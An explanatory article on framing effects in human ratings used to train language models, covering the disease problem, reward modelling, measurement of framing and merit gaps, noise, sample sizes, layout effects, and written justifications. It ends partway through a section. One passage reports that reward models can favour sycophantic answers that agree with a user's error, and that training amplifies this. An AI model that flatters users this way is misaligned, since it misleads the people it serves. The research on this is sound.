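# Rating procedures meant to reduce framing effects in human feedback

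## What a framing effect is and how it enters human feedback

A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from describing the same facts differently. Psychologists have studied such effects since the early 1980s, mostly with questionnaires about money, medicine and public policy. They matter for artificial intelligence because developers train language models partly on human judgments. Developers pay or recruit people, known as raters or annotators, to read a model's outputs and score them, label them, or say which of two is better. If a rater approves of an answer in one wording and rejects the same answer in another, the ratings reflect the wording as well as the rater's opinion of the answer's content, and a model trained on them can learn both.

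A frame is the wording or presentation of an item, the options, or the question put to the rater. The elicitation protocol is everything that determines how the developer obtains a verdict, including the question, layout, instructions, timing, required steps and review. Research on judgment suggests several ways developers can redesign the protocol to reduce framing effects. Whether any of these should work depends on what framing effects are and what causes them.

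### The disease problem

The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs against it. One group of 152 read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, while another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

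| Frame | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Program A: 200 people will be saved (72% chose it) | Program B: a 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, a 2/3 chance that none will (28%) |
| Deaths | Program C: 400 people will die (22%) | Program D: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die, a 2/3 chance that all 600 will (78%) |

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so A and C are the same program. B and D are the same gamble, in which everyone lives with probability 1/3 and everyone dies with probability 2/3. On average the gamble also saves 200 people (1/3 × 600). Preferring either the sure program or the gamble is fine, but switching when only the wording changes is inconsistent, because anyone who prefers A to B has the same grounds for preferring C to D. If the two groups were alike, at least half of people like them would take the sure program under one wording and the gamble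 under the other (72% + 78% − 100% = 50%).

Framing effects violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should produce the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman also saw the reversal among university faculty and physicians. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) says that hundreds of later papers have reported the effect, and that its size varies with the design of the task but does not fall to zero.

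The wordings are arguably not quite equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. This omission probably exaggerates the framing effect, but did not create it. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, varied how much each description stated, and found that the positive or negative slant of the descriptions explained much of the variation in people's choices. An effect remained even when the descriptions stated both the good and bad outcomes of each option, though only 97 participants saw that version. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, and still found the effect among the 477 who chose between complete descriptions.

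### Kinds of frame in a rating task

The disease problem is a case of risky-choice framing, in which the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble are worded as gains or as losses. The label comes from *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998), whose typology most later work follows. A rater could meet such a frame when comparing two chatbot answers about which flood defence a town should build. One answer recommends a defence that will certainly protect 200 of 600 homes, and the other recommends a gamble. Raters may favour the first answer if the outcomes are described as homes saved, but the second if they are described as homes lost.

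Attribute framing is simpler and probably commoner in ratings of AI answers. It describes a single property of a single thing from its good or its bad side. Ground beef can be "75% lean" or "25% fat". A chatbot's answer about a treatment can report that 85% of patients survive five years or that 15% die within five years, and people tend to rate the treatment higher in the first version. If raters carry that impression over to the answer itself, one version of the answer will outscore the other. (The typology also includes goal framing, which stresses either the benefit of acting or the cost of failing to act. Kühberger reports that meta-analyses find very small effects there, most of them statistically insignificant.)

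The question can also carry a frame. "Which answer is safer?" and "Which answer is more dangerous?" ask for the same ranking, but they may lead raters to look for different things. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) varied only the question they asked people who were comparing a vehicle's routes in a simple delivery game. One group answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", a second answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question shifted choices slightly but significantly towards routes on which the vehicle collected more points. The third produced a smaller shift that could have been chance. Each group had only nine people. In a follow-up with ten people per group, a question meant to push people towards one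 criterion pushed them significantly towards another, which suggests that designers don't predict the effects of wording very well.

These questions are not strictly equivalent, because immediate outcomes are not the same as good decisions. Kühberger distinguishes equivalency framing, where both descriptions fit exactly the same facts, from emphasis framing, where each description highlights a different part of the facts. Only equivalency framing violates description invariance. A designer has reason to care about both, because a question that subtly changes the criterion yields data about something the designer did not mean to ask.

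### From ratings to a trained model

Most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models on raters' verdicts. They first fine-tune a language model on example answers. Raters then compare pairs of outputs, and the developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each output a score predicting how much people will approve of it. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

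The usual formula for the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs *y* and *y′* have rewards *r* and *r′*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers *y* is

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r′)).

Fitting the model means finding rewards that reproduce the observed proportions of choices as closely as possible. This process does not distinguish proportions that reflect quality from those that reflect wording.

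Suppose two answers about a treatment are identical, except that one gives the survival rate and the other the death rate. Raters who attended only to content would split evenly. Some of them will be tired or careless and click at random, but random clicks fall on both sides. With 100 comparisons the result will usually land within about 5 percentage points of an even split, and with 10,000 comparisons within about half a point. (Where one answer really is better, random clicks shrink its lead. If 70% of attentive raters prefer it and a fifth of all clicks are random, the recorded figure is 66%. The better answer still wins.)

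If the survival wording attracts 60% of choices, a hundred comparisons will give an estimate of 60%, plus or minus 5 points, and ten thousand will give 60%, plus or minus half a point. The extra data make the wrong number more precise but don't correct it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same point about stress and fatigue among raters. Averaging reduces errors that centre on the right answer, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias in one direction, even if every rater works independently. The paper offers a hypothesis and no new data on raters, but this part of its argument follows from basic statistics.

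The last stage can enlarge the raters' preference. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the training problem, in which the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr). Here r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward. If the original model used the two wordings equally often, the survival wording appears 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

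Real training only approximates this formula, so the exact percentages are illustrative. The direction of the effect has experimental support from a related problem, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to endorse what a user already believes. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses earned the higher average reward. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several new responses made agreement with the error more frequent, and increasingly so as the number of candidates grew. On the remaining prompts, it made agreement rarer. The experiment tested agreement, not wording, so it does not show how much training would amplify a framing effect in the same way.

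Bradley–Terry rewards depend only on differences between outputs, so a question that made raters equally generous towards every output would not affect the rewards. A frame does harm when it applies to only some outputs, or when it changes which qualities raters weigh.

Developers want reason-responsive approval from raters, meaning approval that changes when the merits change and stays the same when only the frame changes. The framing gap is the difference in approval between two frames of the same content, and the merit gap is the difference in approval between two items of unequal quality in the same frame. A rater who approves of everything has a framing gap of zero but is useless, because the merit gap is also zero. Similarly, a new protocol that cut the framing gap from 10 points to 2 and the merit gap from 30 to 6 would make raters less discriminating overall without making them more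 responsive to reasons.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat consistency across equivalent wordings as one mark of a genuine preference, along with stability over time, a link to actual choices, and coherence with the person's related attitudes. Existing feedback is not always consistent across wordings. In a dataset on harmful requests, one rater scored one phrasing of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and another at 0.

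### When a shift is not an error

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, the psychologists behind the "information leakage" account, reject the assumption made so far that equivalent wordings give a rater the same information. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each entails the other, but they are information equivalent only if a listener learns the same things from both. Logically equivalent descriptions can fail this second test because speakers choose their words for reasons. People are more likely to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it started out full, and listeners who hear "half empty" tend to infer that it did. Similarly, "85% survive" may suggest that the usual survival rate is lower.

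Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether inferences like this can produce a framing effect by themselves. Their first experiment, with 414 undergraduates, described a basketball recruit as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants who read "made" valued him at 4.93 and those who read "missed" at 3.42. Other participants read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player performs. Their average guess was 42% of shots made after reading "made", and 49% after reading "missed". The experimenters then gave each guess to a new participant as background, along with the recruit's record in both wordings. Although these participants saw no one-sided description, they valued the recruit at 5.50 when their background figure came from a "made" reader, and at 4.46 when it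 came from a "missed" reader.

Inference alone was therefore enough to create a framing effect. In standardised terms it was about half the size of the standard effect (0.40 against 0.81), although the experiment could not show that the two sizes really differ. The scenario also called the player's record "quite unusual", which may have encouraged people to guess at what was usual. In the second experiment, with 364 people recruited online, the gap between wordings was 2.27 points for those who got all six questions on a basketball quiz wrong and 0.56 points for those who got them all right. Basketball knowledge made no difference to the framing effect in a parallel question about a medical treatment. This fits the account well, since people who know the typical figure have no need to infer it. In an unplanned analysis, however, the pattern held only among women, and men showed no framing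 effect at any level of knowledge.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that people sometimes have no definite preference. A person may value a hat at between $10 and $20 with no exact figure in mind. A rater may likewise have no settled ranking between a blunt, complete answer and a kinder, less complete one. If the rater picks one under the first frame and the other under the second, neither choice conflicts with the rater's values. McKenzie and colleagues cite recent findings that participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently, although Tversky and Kahneman believed that people would want their preferences to be independent of the frame. The findings also show that arguments for and against description invariance have little effect on participants.

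These points are a reason to be slower to call a rater irrational, but they do much less to make the ratings reliable. When a researcher assigns the wording at random, it carries no information, so an inference from it that would work well in conversation gives a false result. When a language model chose the wording, the inference may or may not be sound, but the reward model will reward the wording either way, and the language model can learn to write "85% survive" about treatments that are worse than average. The shift in ratings is then a defect in the training signal even if no rater made a mistake. If stating the typical survival rate in the item makes the framing gap disappear, missing information was probably the cause, and supplying it is a better remedy than asking raters to be more careful.

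### Two views of the cause

When missing information does not explain the shift, there are two competing explanations, with opposite implications for how to design a rating procedure. One is that raters pay shallow attention. They react to the wording of a description because working out what it implies takes effort, and with more thought they would reach the same verdict under either wording. The other is that the frame determines how raters see the problem in the first place, so more thought leaves them with the same frame-dependent answer, perhaps held with more conviction.

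Tversky and Kahneman granted that acting on the nearest available frame can save mental effort, but they thought "the notion of cost of thinking" explained their results poorly. They preferred prospect theory, their own account of risky choice, in which people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each additional unit counts for less than the one before. If felt value is roughly the square root of the number of lives, saving 200 for certain is worth 14.1, against 8.2 for a one-in-three chance of saving 600. In terms of deaths, 400 for certain feels like −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 feels like −16.3, so the gamble looks better. Even a diligent person will therefore choose the sure program when starting from lives saved and the gamble when starting from deaths.

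In another experiment that bears on the dispute, they asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Added up, that pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether one wins or loses, but only 3% chose it. Using real money at smaller stakes gave people more reason to think, but it did not help much, since 60% of a new group still picked the inferior pair. When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

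That gives the second view limited support. Payment is a crude way to make people think, and these bets have a demonstrably right answer, which the disease problem lacks. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a person who sees both versions of the disease problem may still not know which preference to give up. Query theory, a rival account of attribute framing that Leong and colleagues describe, makes the second view more concrete. It holds that the frame determines which evidence a person looks for first, and that the first search turns up the most. A rater who thinks longer after reading "85% survive" could therefore collect more points in the treatment's favour. However, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reviewing research on linguistic framing, stress that its effects are not inevitable, because people can reframe an issue for themselves.

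Five changes to the rating protocol are meant to reduce framing effects. A justification requirement makes raters write down their reasons before or after giving the verdict. Accountability leads raters to expect that they will have to explain the verdict to someone else. Enforced thinking time keeps raters from submitting until a set interval has passed. These three ask for more thought but don't change the frame, so they should work if shallow attention causes the effect, and may do nothing or make it worse if the frame itself is the cause. A rubric has raters score separate criteria before, or instead of, an overall verdict, which can direct attention to merits that the frame left in the background. Joint presentation shows the same rater both framings, or several options, and so supplies the alternative view that people seldom construct unprompted.

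## Measuring the framing effect in a rating task

A designer who adds one of these steps to a protocol needs to check whether it reduced the framing effect and whether it damaged the ratings in some other way. High agreement among raters doesn't establish either, because raters who all lean towards the same wording also agree with each other. The designer has to present the same content in two frames, collect ratings for both, and compare them.

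### The two gaps

Let *p*(*x*, *f*) stand for the share of raters who approve of item *x* in frame *f*. If A and B are two frames of the same item, the framing gap is

F = *p*(*x*, A) − *p*(*x*, B).

If *g* is a better item than *b* and both appear in the same frame, the merit gap is

M = *p*(*g*, *f*) − *p*(*b*, *f*).

When raters give scores, mean scores replace the shares. A study with many items averages F over the items and M over the frames. Frame A should always be the one the designer expects to get more approval, such as the survival wording in the medical example, so that gaps in the opposite direction count as negative. Averaging only the sizes of the gaps would show a framing effect even where none exists. With 100 ratings per frame and true approval of 50% in both, chance alone makes the two observed rates differ by 5 to 6 points on average.

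Measuring both gaps requires at least four cells, with a sound answer and a flawed answer each shown in a survival wording and a death wording. The figures below are invented and show approval under an original protocol and three replacements, each of which halves the framing gap.

| Protocol | Sound, survival | Sound, death | Flawed, survival | Flawed, death | Framing gap | Merit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
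| Original | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 10 | 30 |
| Raters drift towards a coin toss | 60% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 5 | 15 |
| Raters approve of nearly everything | 95% | 92% | 83% | 76% | 5 | 14 |
| Raters discount the wording | 68% | 63% | 38% | 33% | 5 | 30 |

A designer who measured only the framing gap would judge all three protocols equally successful, but only the last makes approval more responsive to reasons. The coin-toss protocol shrinks all the differences between approval rates. The lenient protocol adds the same amount to the log-odds of approval in all four cells, so on that scale the wording has as much influence as before, and the gap shrinks only because approval cannot go above 100%. The ratio F/M distinguishes the last protocol from the other two, falling to a sixth under the last while staying at about a third under the others. Because the ratio becomes erratic when M is small,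 a designer should also look at both gaps.

### Building the test

Writing the pairs is the hardest part. Both versions must give the rater the same facts or ask the same question, and small additions can change either. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a valid pair. They reject a pair in which one version asks whether a response is accurate and the other asks whether it is accurate and complete, because completeness is a second criterion. They also accept a pair in which one version asks how harmful a request is and the other asks how dangerous it is, which is debatable because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous.

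The person who wrote a pair is a poor judge of whether its two versions are equivalent, so other people should check it. They should work separately, should not know which version the designer expects to win, and should not later serve as raters. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) showed each pair of paraphrased rating instructions to three people, who rated how far the two demanded the same task. The average was 76 out of 100, which is good but leaves room for real differences in some pairs. Frames that contain numbers allow a stricter check, in which the checker reads only "85% survive five years" and writes down how many die within five years. It also helps to ask whether the wording led the checker to guess at the usual survival rate.

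Checking with software whether two wordings mean the same thing takes less work than having people read them, but it isn't enough by itself. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the closeness of two lists is used to estimate how similar the sentences are in meaning. Subasic and colleagues had a language model paraphrase existing instructions, and the versions had an average similarity of 0.93 out of a possible 1. But similarity had almost no relation to whether language models acting as judges gave the same verdicts under two wordings (correlation −0.11). Embeddings are useful for finding candidate pairs in a large dataset, but people still have to read the pairs.

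The rating software should assign frames at random. One convenient way is to give each rater half the items in frame A and half in frame B, and never both versions of the same item, so that a generous rater raises approval about equally in both frames. Each rater should work under only one protocol, old or new, also assigned at random, because a rater who has learned to use a rubric can't easily forget it.

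To measure the merit gap, the designer includes items with a known difference in quality. One method is to introduce an error into a correct answer, such as a wrong dose or an invented reference, and then write both versions in both frames. The error should be about as hard to spot as the errors raters meet in real work. If everybody catches it, the merit gap will be near 100 points and may stay there even when raters become much less careful with harder items. Items that only test attention do not solve this problem. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two chatbot responses were, and the researchers included some pairs of identical responses. Raters gave these the top score in 31 of 32 judgments. This check rules out people who click without reading, but it doesn't show how well the others can tell a good answer from a slightly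 worse one.

### The noise floor

Raters sometimes change their verdicts on the same item. The designer measures how often this happens by repeating some items word for word, and the rate of changed verdicts on those repeats is the noise floor. Changed verdicts under a different frame are evidence of a framing effect only if they occur more often than this or go more in one direction than the other.

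About a third of verdicts could change between two frames without any framing effect, judging by a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). People in the study compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had themselves asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the overall figure is uncertain by at least 10 points either way, and the uncertainty is larger still because only ten people made them.

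In a simple model, such noise shrinks both gaps. Suppose each rater has a steady preference but picks the other answer with probability *e*, independently each time. A rater's two answers agree if both match that preference or neither does, so the probability of agreement is (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Setting *e* to 0.2 gives 0.68, the observed figure. (Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been milder than a reversal.) At that error rate, both gaps are multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, or 0.6, so a merit gap of 50 points in steady preferences would be measured as 30.

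A protocol can therefore make raters more careful and also widen the framing gap. If a new step cut *e* from 0.2 to 0.1, the multiplier would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. A framing gap of 10 points would then grow to about 13, even though nobody had become more susceptible to wording, and the merit gap would grow in the same proportion, from 30 to 40. Without repeats and planted items, the designer might see the larger framing gap and discard a useful step.

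For scores, *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a paper on human evaluation of translations, uses the average absolute difference between a person's two scores for the same translation. The designer can compute this average for items whose frame changed between ratings and compare it with the average for items whose frame stayed the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't recall their answer. They say that judging an individual's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. At 5%, that means 300 to 400 items per rater, which is more than many tasks involve. In a shorter task, the designer can pool all raters' repeats, which gives a usable noise floor for the task but does not identify unreliable people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the order of the two responses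 in its repeated pairs. This is a sensible test of stability, but a change of verdict could then come from the order as well as from noise, so some repeats should keep the original layout exactly.

### Between-rater and within-rater designs

In a between-rater design, each person sees an item in only one frame, and the designer compares groups. Raters can't notice the manipulation, and the task resembles real rating work, where they see each answer in a single wording. But the design can't show which people the frame affected. A framing gap of 10 points could mean that a tenth of raters switch and the rest never do, or that many switch in both directions and slightly more go one way.

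A within-rater design shows each person both frames, usually days apart. Because each rater is compared with themselves, differences in generosity between raters don't affect the result, and the design needs fewer ratings. However, some raters will recognise the item and repeat their earlier answer to be consistent, which makes the framing gap look smaller than it would be in ordinary work. Thoughtful raters are probably the most likely to do this. Within-rater results also depend much more on the noise floor, the rate at which raters change their verdict between identical presentations. If that rate is 32%, finding that 30% of raters changed their verdict between frames is very little evidence of a framing effect.

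The between-rater design is usually the safer choice for testing a new protocol. A designer who also wants to know how many individual raters are affected by framing can add a small within-rater sample.

### How many ratings a test needs

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. The matching values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. If all ratings are independent, the number needed in each cell is approximately

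n = 7.85 × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the cells) / (difference to detect)².

Suppose approval is 45% in one frame and 55% in the other. There are two cells, each with *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.2475, and the difference is 0.10:

n = 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.10² ≈ 390 ratings per frame.

Showing that a new protocol halves this gap is far more expensive. The old protocol gives 45% and 55%, and the new one gives 47.5% and 52.5%. The test now concerns the difference between two gaps, 10 points and 5 points, and all four cells contribute noise:

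n = 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2475 + 0.2494 + 0.2494) / 0.05² ≈ 3,100 ratings per cell.

This requires about 12,500 ratings in total. The difference to detect is half as large, which quadruples the number of ratings needed, and the variance is twice as large, which doubles it again. Many small studies that report "no significant reduction" in a framing effect had too few ratings to detect one.

Stronger frames make the test affordable. If approval is 28% in one frame and 68% in the other, and the new protocol brings these to 38% and 58%, the gap falls from 40 points to 20:

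n = 7.85 × (0.2016 + 0.2176 + 0.2356 + 0.2436) / 0.20² ≈ 180 ratings per cell.

About 700 ratings would then be enough. It is reasonable to try a new step on strong frames before paying for the larger test, though a step that helps against a blatant frame may help less against a subtle one.

Detecting a fall in the merit gap from 30 points (65% against 35%) to 15 takes about 330 ratings per cell. A study large enough to detect the halving of a 10-point framing gap would easily detect this, but the study with 180 ratings per cell could miss it.

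A within-rater design needs fewer people and fewer ratings. Suppose 21% of people approve only of the survival wording and 11% only of the death wording, so that 32% switch and the gap is 10 points. The variance of one person's change is 0.32 − 0.10² = 0.31, so the study needs 7.85 × 0.31 / 0.10², or about 245 people. Each rates both wordings, for a total of 490 ratings, compared with 780 in the between-rater design.

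Ratings are seldom independent, because one person supplies many of them. If each rater contributes *m* ratings to a single cell and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 50 ratings per rater and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and 3,100 ratings per cell become about 10,700. Giving every rater items in both frames avoids much of this increase. The number of frame pairs also matters, because thousands of ratings on three pairs give a precise estimate for those three but little basis for expecting the same result from a fourth.

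### Framing and noise in existing feedback

Few existing datasets allow any of these measurements, because developers seldom ask a person to rate the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets that come close to allowing them.

PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, 136 pairs (20%) had scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The reply was identical in only 65 of the 136, and in 44 of those the same model had also produced it, so many of the other differences may reflect real differences between replies. Among the 44, scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 involved content about which nobody would have a real preference, mostly greetings and thanks. These cases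 concern noise rather than framing, and they don't yield a noise rate because the analysis started from inconsistent scores. They do suggest that a designer should not use repeated greetings to find the noise floor for medical answers.

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score each of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). To measure the framing effect, Ghafouri and colleagues looked among these requests for pairs with an embedding similarity of at least 0.70 and found seven. One researcher read the pairs and judged that three were equivalent and that the requests in the other four differed in how harmful they were. In 281 cases, a person had scored both requests in an equivalent pair, and in 47 of these (16.7%) the two scores differed by more than 30 points.

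| Request | People who scored both | Change in mean score | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 0.0 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 90 | +1.1 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a reactor's controls | 91 | −14.9 | 24.2% |

The 16.7% counts large differences in either direction, so it doesn't measure framing. For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their scores by over 30 points, yet the mean hardly changed. Ordinary noise alone could produce this. If a person's scores for the same request were normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 17 points, 22% of repeat scores would differ by more than 30 points. PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so there is no way to tell how much of the switching came from the wording.

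Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction. The four pairs that the researcher thought really did differ in harmfulness had mean differences of 5, 6, 6 and 23 points, and the reactor shift is larger than all but the last. But wording may not explain all of it, because the two reactor requests may not be equally harmful. One asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other how to maximise power while suppressing the automatic shutdown. A reasonable person could find one more alarming. Li and colleagues also had a language model write eleven versions of each original request, running from harmless to plainly harmful, and kept at most two, so similar requests in the dataset may differ in harmfulness by design. The Goldman Sachs pair is even less closely matched. The two requests are equally harmless, but one asks which degrees senior executives commonly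 hold and the other where the chief executive studied.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. This measure does not involve frames, and because requests on one theme can differ greatly in severity, it partly penalises people for telling them apart. The researchers then drew five raters at a time and recorded whether the majority scored a request above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The published 18.6% apparently adds the two counts.

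Some of these flips would happen with any division of the raters. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their requests from the three middle levels of harm, where a majority of five can easily go either way. Comparing random halves would show how many flips to expect by chance. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so the choice of raters matters, but dropping the other half would raise the overall mean by only about half that amount.

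A supplementary survey asked 15 people to score two pairs of rewordings. The average shift was 17.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. Two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because so few large shifts are unlikely to produce such a high average. The survey is also too small to add much. Overall, this work gives good reason to build repeats and paired frames into feedback data from the start, but only weak support for any particular estimate of how common framing effects are.

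### Question order and screen layout

Larger experiments have tested parts of the protocol that designers might consider minor, such as the order of questions. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2022) studied how the structure of a task affects whether people label tweets as hate speech. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters in that study called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. Asking about offensive language first did not similarly raise the share of tweets called offensive, which was 33.8%, compared with 35.4% when that question came second.

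Kern and colleagues followed this up by randomly assigning each of 917 raters to one of five layouts. All five groups had the same definitions and labelled the same 3,000 tweets, and each tweet received three ratings per layout.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
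| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The frequency of each label varied by about 7 points depending on the layout. Raters applied each label least often when both were on one screen, perhaps because ticking one box feels like enough. In the layouts with two long passes, they applied each label less often when it came second, possibly from fatigue.

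The differences carried over into trained models to some extent. Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels from each layout and tested them on tweets from all five. For offensive language, the models trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, against 79.2–80.2% for the others. For hate speech, the one-screen models were in the middle of the range. These results don't show which layout is best, because the test labels came from the same five layouts. The study also had no tweets with an undisputed answer, which would be hard to find for hate speech. It therefore measured something like a framing gap without a merit gap, and its results don't show whether the layouts with more labels made raters more perceptive or merely quicker to object.

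Developers who replace human raters with language models face the same problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs, three times each. The designs varied whether the model judged the two labels together or separately and in which order, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design, but 0.76 when the design changed. A developer who only repeated the same prompt would therefore have overestimated how dependable the labels were.

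The models were more sensitive to the task design than people were. Across the six model designs that did not ask for confidence, the share of tweets labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and the share labeled hate speech had one of 5.1. Across the five human layouts, the figures were 3.3 and 2.7. The comparison is rough because the two sets of designs were not identical. Showing the models six tweets at once lowered their rate of offensive-language labels by 5.9 points, and just asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3.

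The effects sometimes went in opposite directions in people and models. Asking for both labels together lowered the human rate of offensive-language labels by 6 points and raised the models' rate by 2.7. Showing tweets in batches increased hate-speech labels in three models and reduced them in four. A designer therefore can't use a language model in place of people to find out which layout will bias human raters, and a protocol tested on human raters needs to be tested again before a model does the rating.

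## Asking raters to write their reasons

Requiring raters to explain their verdicts is meant to make them attend to the content of an answer and depend less on its wording. A rater who likes a treatment because "85% survive" might realise, while trying to explain why, that 15% die. Psychologists have tested the idea since the 1980s, mostly by asking people to choose between medical treatments, bets or public programs. The results conflict, partly because the experimenters used "justification" to describe quite different tasks.

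### Ways to ask for reasons

Writing out reasons can change a rater's verdict on an item only if the rater writes before recording the verdict, or if the software allows revisions afterwards. Writing after the verdict may still affect later items, because raters who know they will be asked for reasons every time can start preparing them while they read.

Even when raters must write their reasons before giving a rating, many will form a preference within seconds and then write to defend it. A free rationale ("explain your choice") encourages this. An alternative is to have raters list the advantages and disadvantages of each option in separate boxes. A rater comparing two chatbot answers then has four boxes to fill, and two of them, for the preferred answer's disadvantages and the other answer's advantages, call for points against the rater's preference. Lists take longer, and raters can fill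 the boxes with trivia, but they prompt raters to consider points that a first impression would not supply.

A one-line reason is quick to write and usually records the main point, while a paragraph leaves room for second thoughts but also for padding. Developers must also decide whether to require reasons for every item or only for a sample. Sampling saves money, but if raters know in advance which items need reasons, only those verdicts are likely to benefit. In that case, if writing reasons cuts the framing gap from 10 points to 6 and the developer requires it for 20% of items, the gap over the whole dataset falls only to 9.2 points (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10). If the request appears only after the verdict, raters have a motive to prepare for every item, but the procedure then depends on their expecting to explain themselves, which makes it similar to accountability.

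### The early experiments

Two experiments, by Fagley and Miller (1987) and Levin and Chapman (1990), asked every participant for a justification and still found framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) reviewed this work in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* before running their own, much larger test. They point out that neither earlier experiment had a comparison group without justification, so the results show that writing reasons does not always remove the effect but cannot show whether it reduces it.

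In 1991, Miller and Fagley gave people the disease problem and several choices between monetary gambles, and asked half of them for a rationale. Their overall analysis found a significant framing effect only among people who gave no rationale, and later writers often cite it as proof that giving reasons reduces framing effects. The results for individual problems are less consistent. Two problems produced a framing effect among people who gave no rationale, and a different problem produced one among people who did. Several other problems produced no framing effect in either group, so we can't tell from them whether writing reasons helped.

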